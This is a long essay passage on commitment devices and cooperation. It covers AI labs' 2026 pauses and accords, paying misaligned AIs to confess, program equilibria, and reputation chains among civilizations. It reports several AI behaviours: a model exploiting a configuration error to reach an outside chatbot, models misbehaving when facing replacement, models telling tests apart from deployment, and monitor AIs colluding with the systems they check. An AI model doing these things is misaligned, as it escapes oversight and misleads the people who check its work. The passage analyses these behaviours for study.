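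In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run of this kind remained on hold. OpenAI also added monitoring that used roughly 20% as much computing power as what it monitored. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

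The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a monitoring model caught it and that OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with its models cut off from the internet. Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters this was not the company's first pause and probably not its last. OpenAI also decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's safety requirements.

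OpenAI made sacrifices to pause, so the pauses are better evidence than a statement of good intentions. But the company alone decided when to stop and restart, and it can decide differently next time. It also had selfish reasons to stop, since its own systems were out of control. Suppose a careful company would pause after such an incident 90% of the time and a careless one 60% of the time. Someone who thought OpenAI equally likely to be either should raise their estimate that it is careful from 50% to only 60% after seeing it pause.

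Anthropic slowed its own development in November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise. It postponed the early training of its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also said it would wait 14 days before using a newly trained AI to research future models. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

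Defenders of flexibility can fairly cite this episode, because Anthropic slowed down less than two weeks after its shares began trading, though no rule required it to. But six weeks is a short delay, and Anthropic's new shareholders will have more to lose from a long one.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) relies heavily on reputation. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, whose position also speeds up the field. However, recruits can reward a practice only if they can see it, and a reputation for caution matters least to a company that is about to win outright.

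### The legal risk in slowing down together

When one AI developer pauses alone, its rivals can carry on, so the obvious remedy is to pause together. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported on September 11 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked at a staff meeting about a voluntary pause coordinated with rival companies.

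A week later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

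Antitrust law exists because competitors who agree to sell less usually harm their customers. A pact to delay dangerous models can look similar from outside, even if its purpose is to protect the public. The prisoners in the earlier example needed an enforceable promise, but developers who sign one may be creating evidence against themselves. Even if the subscribers lose, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep any commitment vague. A statute that required every developer to slow down would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with each other.

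On September 29 the leaders of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. They agreed to maintain internal controls, have a team check that these work, hire independent auditors and set up board committees to read the results. None of these four steps requires a company to slow down. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The one-page text sets no penalties and gives the government no power to block a model, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*.

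On November 30, OpenAI went further and proposed an industry-wide limit on how far AI may surpass human abilities. It pledged not to build superintelligence in a way that would make humanity lose control of its future, even if that meant never building it, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the competitive disadvantage caused by its September pause as a reason for common standards.

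OpenAI's proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits. It would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that different laboratories' scores are hard to compare, and outsiders can't check OpenAI's own figures, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer needs some way to measure its rivals' restraint before it can make its own restraint conditional on theirs.

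### Offering to pay an AI

A developer may also want to make promises to its own models. Suppose a company can't tell that an AI it has trained is misaligned, meaning that the AI's aims conflict with the company's. The AI could reveal its misalignment, or keep quiet and help other AIs take control later. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes offering the AI compensation for cooperating.

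Under this proposal, an AI that admits to being misaligned would get a reward almost immediately, such as computing time in a secure environment or a donation to a cause it cares about. An AI that declined a chance to help with a takeover would get a far larger reward later, once humans were very rich and had tools good enough to check what it had done.

Developers can't get the same result by training the AI to confess. If they rewarded the words "I am misaligned" during training, any model would learn to produce them, whether or not they were true. The offer has to appeal to aims the AI already has.

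Let *h* be the chance that humans stay in control if the AI cooperates, and Δ the amount by which its defection would lower that chance. Let *T* be what a takeover is worth to the AI, *C* what the payment is worth to it, and *k* the chance that humans pay. If it gets nothing when it defects and humans win anyway, it should cooperate when

*h·k·C* > Δ·*T*.

The proposal has an equivalent condition for an AI that is certain of payment. With *h* = 0.65, Δ = 0.05 and *T* = 100, a certain payment has to be worth more than about 7.7 to the AI. If the AI sees only a one-in-four chance of payment, the payment has to be worth more than about 31. If the AI's defection would lower humanity's chances by 0.6 instead of 0.05, even a certain payment has to be worth more than 92.

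Deals of this kind therefore suit AIs that can't do much damage alone, and AIs with diminishing returns to resources, for which a large fortune is nearly as good as the whole universe. They offer little protection against an AI that could take over by itself, which is the kind of agent the cooperation argument is about.

### Why an AI might doubt the offer

The AI would be in the position of the farmer's neighbour, who has to help today and trust her to pay tomorrow. Humans who had survived the danger might see no reason to spend a fortune on paperclips for a machine that once considered betraying them. The AI couldn't sue them, because it has no legal standing. (Whether the AI would keep its own side of a longer bargain depends on the questions that the toxin puzzle raised.)

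The proposal gives several reasons to think humans might pay. The cost would be tiny compared with the wealth of a civilization spreading through space, many of the people who made the promise might still be alive, and most people would think breaking it was wrong. According to the proposal, an AI of roughly human ability would also have even less reason to trust some unknown future AI, which would have promised it nothing and might not value keeping promises.

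A legal arrangement could provide some of the missing enforcement. American law already lets people leave money in trust for a pet and name a person who can go to court if the trustee misuses it. A developer could similarly give money to an independent foundation, under a contract that lets the foundation sue if the company breaks its promises to a model. The proposal itself suggests setting money aside, and giving that money to a foundation would put the immediate payments out of the company's reach. It would do less to secure the large reward, because nobody can deposit a share of wealth that doesn't exist yet, and today's courts and foundations might not survive the changes that create it.

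The company's record of keeping promises would then matter more. The proposal recommends paying early AIs that disclose misalignment, partly to show later AIs that the promises are real. It also recommends publishing the commitments online, where models will learn of them. But a model that learns about these promises from the internet can also learn what happened to the promise to pause. If a company wants an AI to believe its promises, it would do well to make only those it is sure to keep.

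### Keeping old models' weights

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. It also said it would interview models before retiring them and record any preferences they expressed, though it did not commit to acting on those preferences. It made these commitments partly for safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement.

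Anthropic promised in a public statement to preserve model weights. Nobody outside the company can enforce that promise, and no model can take the company to court. The promise is still fairly believable because storing a model costs little compared with training one. Anthropic would gain almost nothing by deleting the weights and would embarrass itself if anyone found out.

Anthropic has promised to store its models' weights but not to run them, and stored weights do nothing until someone runs them. If the company failed, its promise would lapse, and its creditors might sell or delete the files. The promise gives some reassurance to a model that cares about continuing to exist, but none to one that wants resources or influence.

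### Telling a real offer from a test

Developers often test models in invented situations, such as a fake chance to escape or a forged email from an executive, so a model offered a generous payment to confess may suspect another test. Suppose it thinks that nine in ten such offers are tests. In a test, it would receive nothing, and its confession would help the developer retrain it, leaving it worse off by 1 unit. It should then confess only if a real payment is worth more than 9 units to it.

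The developer could promise to pay even when the situation turns out to be a test. The model would then be paid for confessing either way, so it would no longer need to know whether it was being tested. But a model with harmless aims would have a reason to claim sinister ones, so the developer would need to verify confessions before paying.

A second remedy is a password that staff may use only when they are telling the truth. Staff would still run deceptive tests without the password, and if a model asked for it during one, they would decline to give it. This works only if nobody ever uses the password in a lie. One researcher in a hurry could ruin it, and a model can't easily check whether that has happened, because the company controls almost everything the model sees. An outside auditor with access to the company's tests could confirm that staff follow the rule, if the model had some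 reason to trust the auditor.

The model's uncertainty can even make the promise of a later reward more effective. *Let's compensate misaligned AIs* suggests telling an AI in advance that humans will someday simulate it many times at the moment when it could betray them. If the AI thought nine in ten such moments were simulations, the chance that its betrayal would do harm would fall tenfold. In the earlier example, a payment worth less than 1 would then be enough, provided that humans also rewarded good behaviour inside the simulations. Like Matolcsi's plan for sparing humanity, this stops working if the AI finds out whether it is in a simulation.

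The people offering these deals also have reasons for doubt. A commenter on a Redwood Research blog post about such deals worried that a scheming AI might exaggerate how dangerous its successor would be, to get a better deal and stop progress unnecessarily. Other critics fear that individual researchers would make private bargains with models that are very good at manipulating people. A company could reduce that danger by letting only a few named people make offers, with fixed terms and a public record. An honest AI could then also check whether the person making the promise had the authority to keep it.

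## Programs that read each other's code: commitment that others can inspect

The two prisoners could not cooperate because neither could bind himself or see whether the other had done so. Suppose each writes a computer program to choose for him. Each program reads the other's full code before choosing, and the prisoners can't change the programs after submitting them. A program can then base its choice on the other's code.

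In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the stable outcomes of such games "program equilibria". A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others stay the same. Submitting a program commits a player to a plan and lets the other players see that commitment.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

In this literature, cooperating means staying silent and defecting means confessing. As before, each player scores 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector scores 4 and its partner scores 0.

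Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, call it CliqueBot and point out that two researchers had already found it in the 1980s. If both prisoners submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one submits anything else, the texts don't match, so the other's CliqueBot defects and the prisoner who switched gets at most 2. Neither prisoner can gain by switching, and they can't be tempted to defect later because they have no choices left to make.

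Two programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves will both defect if one contains an extra space, or if one words the same rule differently, as "if the texts differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Superintelligences bound to slightly different pacts would have the same problem. Caspar Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that two players who can talk beforehand might agree on a text, but people who write complicated programs independently are unlikely to produce matching ones.

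Programs of this kind can also enforce unfair deals. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, restate Tennenholtz's general result that such programs can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as he could secure if the others set out to punish him. For the prisoners, that means at least 2 each. One prisoner could therefore submit a program that cooperates 80% of the time if the other's program always cooperates. The second prisoner would get 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and the first 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.2. The second does better by accepting, since he would get at most 2 by refusing. A player who can publish his program before the other has written one has a reason to demand such a split, which could start a commitment race.

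### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted programs that could recognise a cooperative partner however its code was written. Their FairBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. As long as its logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, they always cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This result is not obvious, because each program needs proof that the other will cooperate, and it would seem just as consistent for both to defect.

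Löb's theorem concerns formal systems that can do arithmetic and can therefore describe their own proofs. Such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for statements S that it can also prove outright. So to show that S has a proof, it is enough to prove the if-then statement.

Let the statement be "both FairBots cooperate".

1. Suppose that the statement has a proof.
2. Each FairBot will then find a proof that the other cooperates.
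3. Each will therefore cooperate, which makes the statement true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 rely only on the text of the two programs, so the formal system can prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the statement has a proof.
6. Each FairBot finds it, and both cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate because each searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. A program that defects if it can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates, sounds more generous than FairBot. But two such programs will defect against each other, by the same argument with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped.

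Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, settled what happens when this program meets a FairBot with the same limit on the length of its proofs. FairBot defects and the other program cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite choices. If FairBot cooperated, the other program would have to defect, but FairBot never cooperates with a defector. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof.

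Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different formal systems. Andrew Critch proved that they still cooperate if each considers only proofs up to some length, provided the limits are high enough, so they don't need unlimited time.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which Barasz and colleagues consider a waste, since defecting would earn 4 instead of 3. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate. A pact that worked like PrudentBot would protect weak agents only if they were prepared to punish defectors.

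The main practical difficulty is finding the proofs. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

### Cooperating by simulation

A program could instead run the other program to see what it does, and then copy its action. But if both programs do this, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on forever.

Oesterheld (2018) found a simple fix in *Robust program equilibrium*. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move.

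Suppose both prisoners submit this program with ε = 0.05. Each program has a 5% chance of cooperating at once and otherwise simulates the other, which follows the same rule. The resulting chain contains (1 − ε)/ε = 19 simulations on average, and the chance that it contains more than 100 is about 0.6%. It always ends with a program that cooperates at once. Each program above it in the chain copies that choice, so both prisoners get 3.

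If one prisoner switches to a program that always defects, the other's program will cooperate with it 5% of the time. The defector then gets 0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.1 on average, less than the 3 he would have got by not switching.

| ε | Average number of simulations between two copies | Score of a program that always defects | Score of Oesterheld's program against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 | 2.02 | 1.98 |
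| 0.05 | 19 | 2.10 | 1.90 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

A smaller ε costs more computing time but loses less to defectors. At 0.5 or above, the program no longer deters them.

This approach works even on programs that nobody can understand, because it only has to run them. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that it is also compatible with the other repair: a program of Oesterheld's type and one that looks for proofs will cooperate with each other. Agents that arrived at different methods could therefore still belong to the same pact, which CliqueBots could not.

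With three players, each program has to simulate two others, so with ε = 0.05 each simulation starts 1.9 more on average, and there are about 600 simulations at the tenth level. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes in advance how deep the simulations can go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't sustain every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

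All these simulations have to be faithful, because a program that could detect when it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

### What language models do with each other's code

Early attempts to hold such games between real programs went badly. Oesterheld recalls a tournament in which many entries searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

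Language models can read code much better than those entries could. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate ten times in a row with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Its accuracy fell only to 84% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

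Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the Kimi-K2 model write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, both agents wrote a program, and the programs played a ten-round game. Before the next stage, each agent could read the other's last program and rewrite its own. Some agents had instructions only to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

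The deceptive agents wrote programs meant to mislead but did not do much better than their opponents. The honest agents lost a little to the other two types. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler over time as the agents settled on rewarding cooperation and punishing defection.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated which type would spread if successful types became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents was stable, and so was a population of deceptive agents. In a game where two players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong colour, the agents that simply maximized their score took over.

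These results provide little evidence about how well code works as a commitment device. An agent could replace its program after every stage, so each program bound it for only ten rounds. The programs relied most on reading the opponent's code in the first stage, and afterward mostly reacted to earlier rounds. Much of the cooperation may therefore have come from repeated play, which can support cooperation without anyone reading code.

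### Knowing only part of the other's program

Agents will often know something about each other without having the full code. For example, two AI systems may know only that the same company trained them. Duclaux and colleagues modelled this with eight programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. Each program receives a clue about which of the eight it is facing. It cooperates if the clue implies at least, say, an 80% chance that the opponent is one it would cooperate with if it knew which program it was facing.

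They measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the clue removes. With the 80% rule and clues about how the opponent behaves, everyone defected at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed only 50% confidence began to cooperate at 0.14, while those that needed certainty cooperated only at full transparency.

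Such a sharp threshold may depend on the choice of these eight programs. The results of two pairings also depend on an open question about how long certain proofs must be. If the less expected answer is correct, high transparency still leads to cooperation, but not through a single threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues see cooperation between AI systems as a danger, because developers use some systems to check the work of others, and a checker that cooperates with the system it is checking will keep quiet about what it finds. They therefore suggest limiting what such systems can learn about each other. The cooperation argument requires agents to be able to learn about each other, since agents that can't recognise one another have to spare everyone or no one.

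### The Open-Strategy Dictator Game

The prisoners are equals, but the cooperation argument is about a strong agent that has a weak one at its mercy. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) models this case with two species that meet in space. One is so far ahead that it can do as it likes, and it can also study how the other makes decisions.

One player, the dictator, has 60 units and can either split them equally with the other player, the recipient, or keep them all. Each player's strategy is a short document in plain English that describes what the player would do as dictator, and the dictator's choice can depend on the recipient's document. A language model reads both documents and determines what the dictator's strategy requires. In Glass's tournament, each of nine strategies played all nine, including a copy of itself, once as dictator and once as recipient.

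Glass values *v* units at ln(1 + *v*), so that each extra unit is worth less than the last. Taking everything is worth ln 61 = 4.11 to the dictator, and half is worth ln 31 = 3.43. Sharing therefore costs the dictator 4.11 − 3.43 = 0.68 and gains the recipient 3.43. The ratio of the gain to the cost, which Glass calls the exchange rate, is

ln 31 / (ln 61 − ln 31) ≈ 5.07.

A strategy can thus afford to share with five others if this persuades just one more dictator to share with it.

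| Strategy | Rule | Whom it took from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Treat the other as it would treat me | Selfish | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Take from the selfish and from anyone generous to them | All but Mirror, Conditional cooperator and its own copy | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat the other as it would treat someone who always shares | Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish | 57.65 |
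| Conditional cooperator | Share with those who share on condition of reciprocity | Generous, Selfish | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with strategies that seem kind or cooperative | Selfish | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the other would share among themselves | Selfish | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Share if the other's choice depends in a complex way on whom it meets | Generous, Selfish | 52.86 |
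| Generous | Always share | Nobody | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | Everyone | 40.43 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Generous came second to last because four strategies took from it. The exchange rate also explains the narrow gap at the top. Cooperation coalition gained 5 × 0.677 = 3.38 by taking from five strategies that Mirror shared with, but lost 3.43 because Chivalry took from it in return.

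Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both want to reward cooperation and punish greed, yet they take from each other. The coalition punishes programs that always share, because their sharing helps selfish programs survive, while Chivalry punishes any program that would harm those that always share. Glass suggests that a first contact might fail in this way, with each side correctly seeing the other as a violator of its moral code.

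He also calculated which strategies would survive if successful ones became more common. When he made success count heavily, about 80% of random starting populations ended up as equal parts Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, and Generous, which is unconditionally kind, died out even though nearly everyone shared. In the other 20%, Chivalry survived and Generous survived under its protection. This second outcome is stable only if the exchange rate is above 4. If about a tenth of the strategies' authors care only about everyone's total welfare, every starting population ends in the first outcome instead.

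### What the exchange rate means for the pact

In the notation of the cooperation argument, an agent loses *c* = 0.68 by sparing a weaker agent and gains *b* = 3.43 by being spared. So *c*/*b* is about 0.20, compared with 0.5 in the earlier example. An agent with a 90% chance of meeting a stronger one should therefore spare everyone if more than about 22% of powerful agents are bound, instead of 56%.

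That condition is much easier to meet, but Glass chose both the endowment and the formula for its value. With 6 units instead of 60, *c*/*b* would be 0.40, and with 6,000 it would be 0.09. Glass acknowledges that all his cooperative conclusions depend on diminishing returns. If every unit were worth the same, *c*/*b* would be 1 and sparing everyone would never be worthwhile, as is the case for the AI that values every paperclip equally.

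The result also depends on the players not knowing which role they will have. If we count only the rounds in which each strategy was dictator, Selfish comes first with 9 × 4.11 = 37.0, and Mirror gets 31.6. A player who knew they would always be dictator should therefore submit Selfish, and an agent that has learned that it is the strongest is in that position.

### The judge's part in the result

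Claude Opus 4.6 judged the tournament, and Glass then had two other models judge the same 81 pairings. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with the original decision in 79 of them and Claude Fable 5 in 78. The disagreements were all about borderline cases, such as whether Anti-exploiter treats the selfish so generously that it deserves punishment. The high agreement shows that the documents were clear to language models, though models trained on similar writing may also share habits of interpretation.

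One such habit affects which strategy wins. When Mirror meets its own copy, each should share if and only if the other would. Both sharing and both taking are consistent with this rule, and nothing in the document determines which happens. Settling the same question for FairBot required Löb's theorem. Here the judge decided that both would share, reasoning that a strategy based on reciprocity is cooperative in spirit, but two minds in different galaxies would have no judge to make that choice for them. If the judge had decided that both copies would take, with everything else unchanged, Mirror would have scored 56.30 and dropped from first place to a tie for third.

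More importantly, the judge carries out each strategy as written. Its instructions are to follow only the dictator's document, so a dictator whose document promises to share will share, even though taking would gain it 0.68. Glass says that a dictator can never depart from its strategy unobserved in this game, and he treats this as the reason conditional strategies succeed. But it also means that all nine players are bound before the game begins. The tournament can therefore show which promises are worth making if everyone keeps them, but not whether a powerful agent can make a promise that it will keep.

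Suppose documents are not always binding, and two Mirrors meet, each playing both roles. One will certainly share, and the other will do as its document says with probability *k*. The first gives up 0.68 and can expect to get back *k* × 3.43, so it gains from the exchange if *k* is above 0.20. The high exchange rate therefore makes it sensible to trust fairly unreliable partners, but it doesn't make them more reliable, because a dictator that isn't bound still gains 0.68 by ignoring its document.

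### Which agents have code that others can read

The closest real equivalent to a submitted program is probably a smart contract, a program run by a network of computers. Anyone can read it, and if its author has left no way to change it, it will run as written. But it controls only the money or other assets that somebody has placed in it, so it could hold the farmer's deposit but couldn't stop an army.

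Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to divide up its donations. Trading firms, by contrast, hide their trading programs because a competitor who could read one could profit at the firm's expense. In auctions, the seller often publishes the rule for choosing a winner while the bidders keep their methods secret.

Governments also have something like source code in their constitutions and laws, but people have to carry these out and can refuse, as Charles II did when he suspended his own rules for repaying lenders.

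AI systems are programs, but their behaviour comes from neural networks. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes these networks as long lists of numbers that other agents can't interpret. It proposes that AI agents write their strategies as ordinary code, which a language model can read. However, the network that wrote one strategy could still write a different one later.

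### Whether the code on display is the code that runs

Duclaux and colleagues consider a game in which each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but acts differently. They prove that the only stable outcomes are then those of the ordinary game without programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players defect, because a player who secretly switches to defecting doesn't change what the other sees, and so doesn't change what the other does.

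If a safety inspector can only run a program on certain inputs, the program can behave well on those and do anything on the rest. Testing deters cheating only if the program can't tell a test from real use, and some AI systems can tell the difference.

Reading a program's code doesn't show that its owner is committed to it if the owner can run something else. Suppose a superintelligence sends its code across a thousand light years, and the code would spare the weak. The receiver can prove theorems about the file or run it as often as it likes. It will learn exactly what the file would do, but not whether the sender runs it, has kept an override, or has built a second mind that follows a different rule. To find that out, someone would have to inspect the sender's machine and keep watching it.

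The pact between superintelligences partly avoids this difficulty, because a strong agent that meets a weaker one can inspect it thoroughly. The strong agent can take the weaker one's hardware apart, search for hidden copies and simulate how the weaker one would have treated agents weaker still. It can therefore follow the pact and spare only agents that are bound by it. If it does, joining can benefit an agent even when few others are bound.

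The weak agent can't inspect the strong one in the same way. It has to decide whether to join long before they meet, and when they do meet, the strong agent can take what it wants, regardless of what its code used to be. Even if the strong agent can learn which weak agents deserve mercy by reading their code, that gives it no reason to be merciful.

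## Agents that cannot bind themselves: what repetition, reputation and outside enforcement can replace

A strong agent that can't bind itself may still have a reason to spare a weaker one if an even stronger agent may arrive later and find out what it did.

Suppose civilization B discovers a far weaker civilization, A. B can spare A, which leaves each of them with 2, or take what it wants, which leaves B with 3 and A with 0. A can't retaliate, so if nobody else existed, B would take. But a still stronger civilization, C, later discovers B and has the same choice about B. Then D discovers C, and so on up the chain. If every civilization takes, one in the middle of the chain gets 3 when it meets its weaker neighbour and 0 when it meets its stronger one. If every civilization spares, it gets 2 each time, for a total of 4.

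The proposed rule is that each civilization treats a weaker one as that one treated the civilization below it. This version of the cooperation argument doesn't assume that civilizations can bind themselves. None of them promises anything, and each does whatever is best for it when it acts.

### A punishment that pays for itself

The simplest form of the rule undermines itself. Suppose B takes from A, so the rule requires C to take from B. D then sees from C's record that C took from somebody weaker, and takes from C. If C expects D to do this, C does better to spare B, because it gives up 1 now and gets 2 later. B can work this out, so the rule doesn't deter B from taking.

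Research on indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others, ran into the same difficulty. Under simple scoring, refusing to help a cheat harms one's own reputation, which *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* describes as the method's weak point. According to *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, the economist Robert Sugden's answer was to track each person's standing. Everybody starts in good standing and loses it only by failing to help somebody who is in good standing.

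Under this rule, each civilization in the chain spares those in good standing and takes from the others. It loses its own good standing only by taking from a civilization in good standing.

This rule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if each civilization thinks it more likely than not that a stronger one will find it. To prove this, we must check every possible situation, including those that arise only after somebody has broken the rule. Each civilization makes one choice, so there are two situations to check. Let *p* be the chance that a stronger civilization comes.

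- **The weaker civilization is in good standing.** Sparing it brings 2 now and an expected 2*p* later. Taking brings 3 now and nothing later, because any stronger civilization will take in turn. Sparing is better when 2 + 2*p* > 3, which means *p* > 1/2.
- **The weaker civilization has lost its standing.** Neither choice affects the stronger one's own standing, so it can expect 2*p* later in any case. Taking brings 3 + 2*p* and sparing brings 2 + 2*p*, so it takes.

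Nobody gains by departing from the rule in either situation, which completes the proof. (Whatever a civilization would keep if nobody stronger came is the same for both choices, so it makes no difference.)

A civilization that punishes a violator gains 1 by doing so, so it needs no commitment, unlike the neighbour who threatened to wreck the farmer's barn. The threshold for *p* is the same one we found earlier for agents that can recognise exactly who is bound, with *c* = 1 and *b* = 2. In the chain, a stronger civilization needs to know only what the weaker one did, and doesn't have to inspect its code.

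The rule also protects a species that has never met a weaker one and so has never had a chance to mistreat it. The pact among bound agents did not cover such species. It is less clear whether the rule would protect humans, because a stronger civilization might count the animals we farm as the weaker species below us.

### Where the chain breaks

A civilization that knows it is the strongest will still take from weaker ones. If only that civilization knows, the damage may stop there, because the others still have reason to hold back. But if everybody knows which civilization is strongest, the second strongest can expect no mercy from it and so takes too. The same reasoning then applies to each weaker civilization in turn, as in Oesterheld's donation ladder.

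A little doubt about the other player's motives can sometimes prevent this kind of unravelling. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a 1982 result about the prisoner's dilemma played a known number of times. Backward induction implies that two selfish players will defect from the start. But if the game is long enough and each thinks the other might not act purely from calculated self-interest, they can cooperate for much of it, because a selfish player has a reason to appear cooperative while many rounds remain.

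Such doubt helps the chain much less, because no civilization acts on the one below it twice. Suppose everybody knows which link is last, but each civilization has a chance *h* of being principled, which means it follows the rule whatever the consequences. The next-to-last civilization gets 2 + 2*h* by sparing and 3 by taking, so it spares only if *h* is above one half. If *h* is lower, it takes unless it is principled, and the civilization below it faces the same odds. With a known last link, the rule holds only if most civilizations are bound to it.

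Li and Lukyanov (2025), in *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game*, studied a game closely related to the chain. Each agent plays twice, first as a young agent with an old partner and then as an old agent with a young one. A young agent that cheats a cooperative partner gets a mark on its record, which only its next partner sees. Some agents are honest and always cooperate with a partner whose record is clean. The rest are selfish and always cheat when old, since they have no future partners, but they may cooperate when young to keep a clean record.

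Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 1 and cheating a cooperator is worth 1.5. If a third of agents or fewer are honest, no selfish young agent cooperates. If at least half are honest, all of them cooperate with partners who have clean records. If cheating a cooperator is instead worth 3 and 60% of agents are honest, the selfish young may all cooperate or all cheat, depending on what they expect of one another. By Li and Lukyanov's formula, they all end up cooperating if they expect more than about 24% of the selfish young to cooperate, and all end up cheating if they expect fewer.

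If no agents are honest, nobody in this game cooperates. Reputation multiplies the effect of bound agents, but it can't replace them when everybody knows who moves last.

### Hidden histories

The proof also assumed that a stronger civilization always learns what a weaker one did. Suppose it detects a violation only with probability *e*. A civilization that takes then has a 1 − *e* chance of passing for innocent, so sparing is better only when *p·e* > 1/2. With *p* = 0.9, stronger civilizations have to detect at least 56% of violations. If they also mistake a share *m* of the innocent for violators, sparing others no longer guarantees being spared, and the condition becomes *p*(*e* − *m*) > 1/2.

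Tracking standing takes more information than keeping a simple score. When D learns that C took from B, D has to find out whether B deserved it. That depends on what B did to A, and on whether A deserved that. C has an incentive to claim that B was a violator, and B may no longer exist to deny it.

Agents that can edit their own records are in an even worse position. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) models a large population whose members keep meeting new partners. After each meeting, a player can erase the new entry from its record, much as a restaurant might bribe a customer to withdraw a bad review. Its partners see the remaining entries but not how many meetings it has had, so they can't tell whether any entries are missing.

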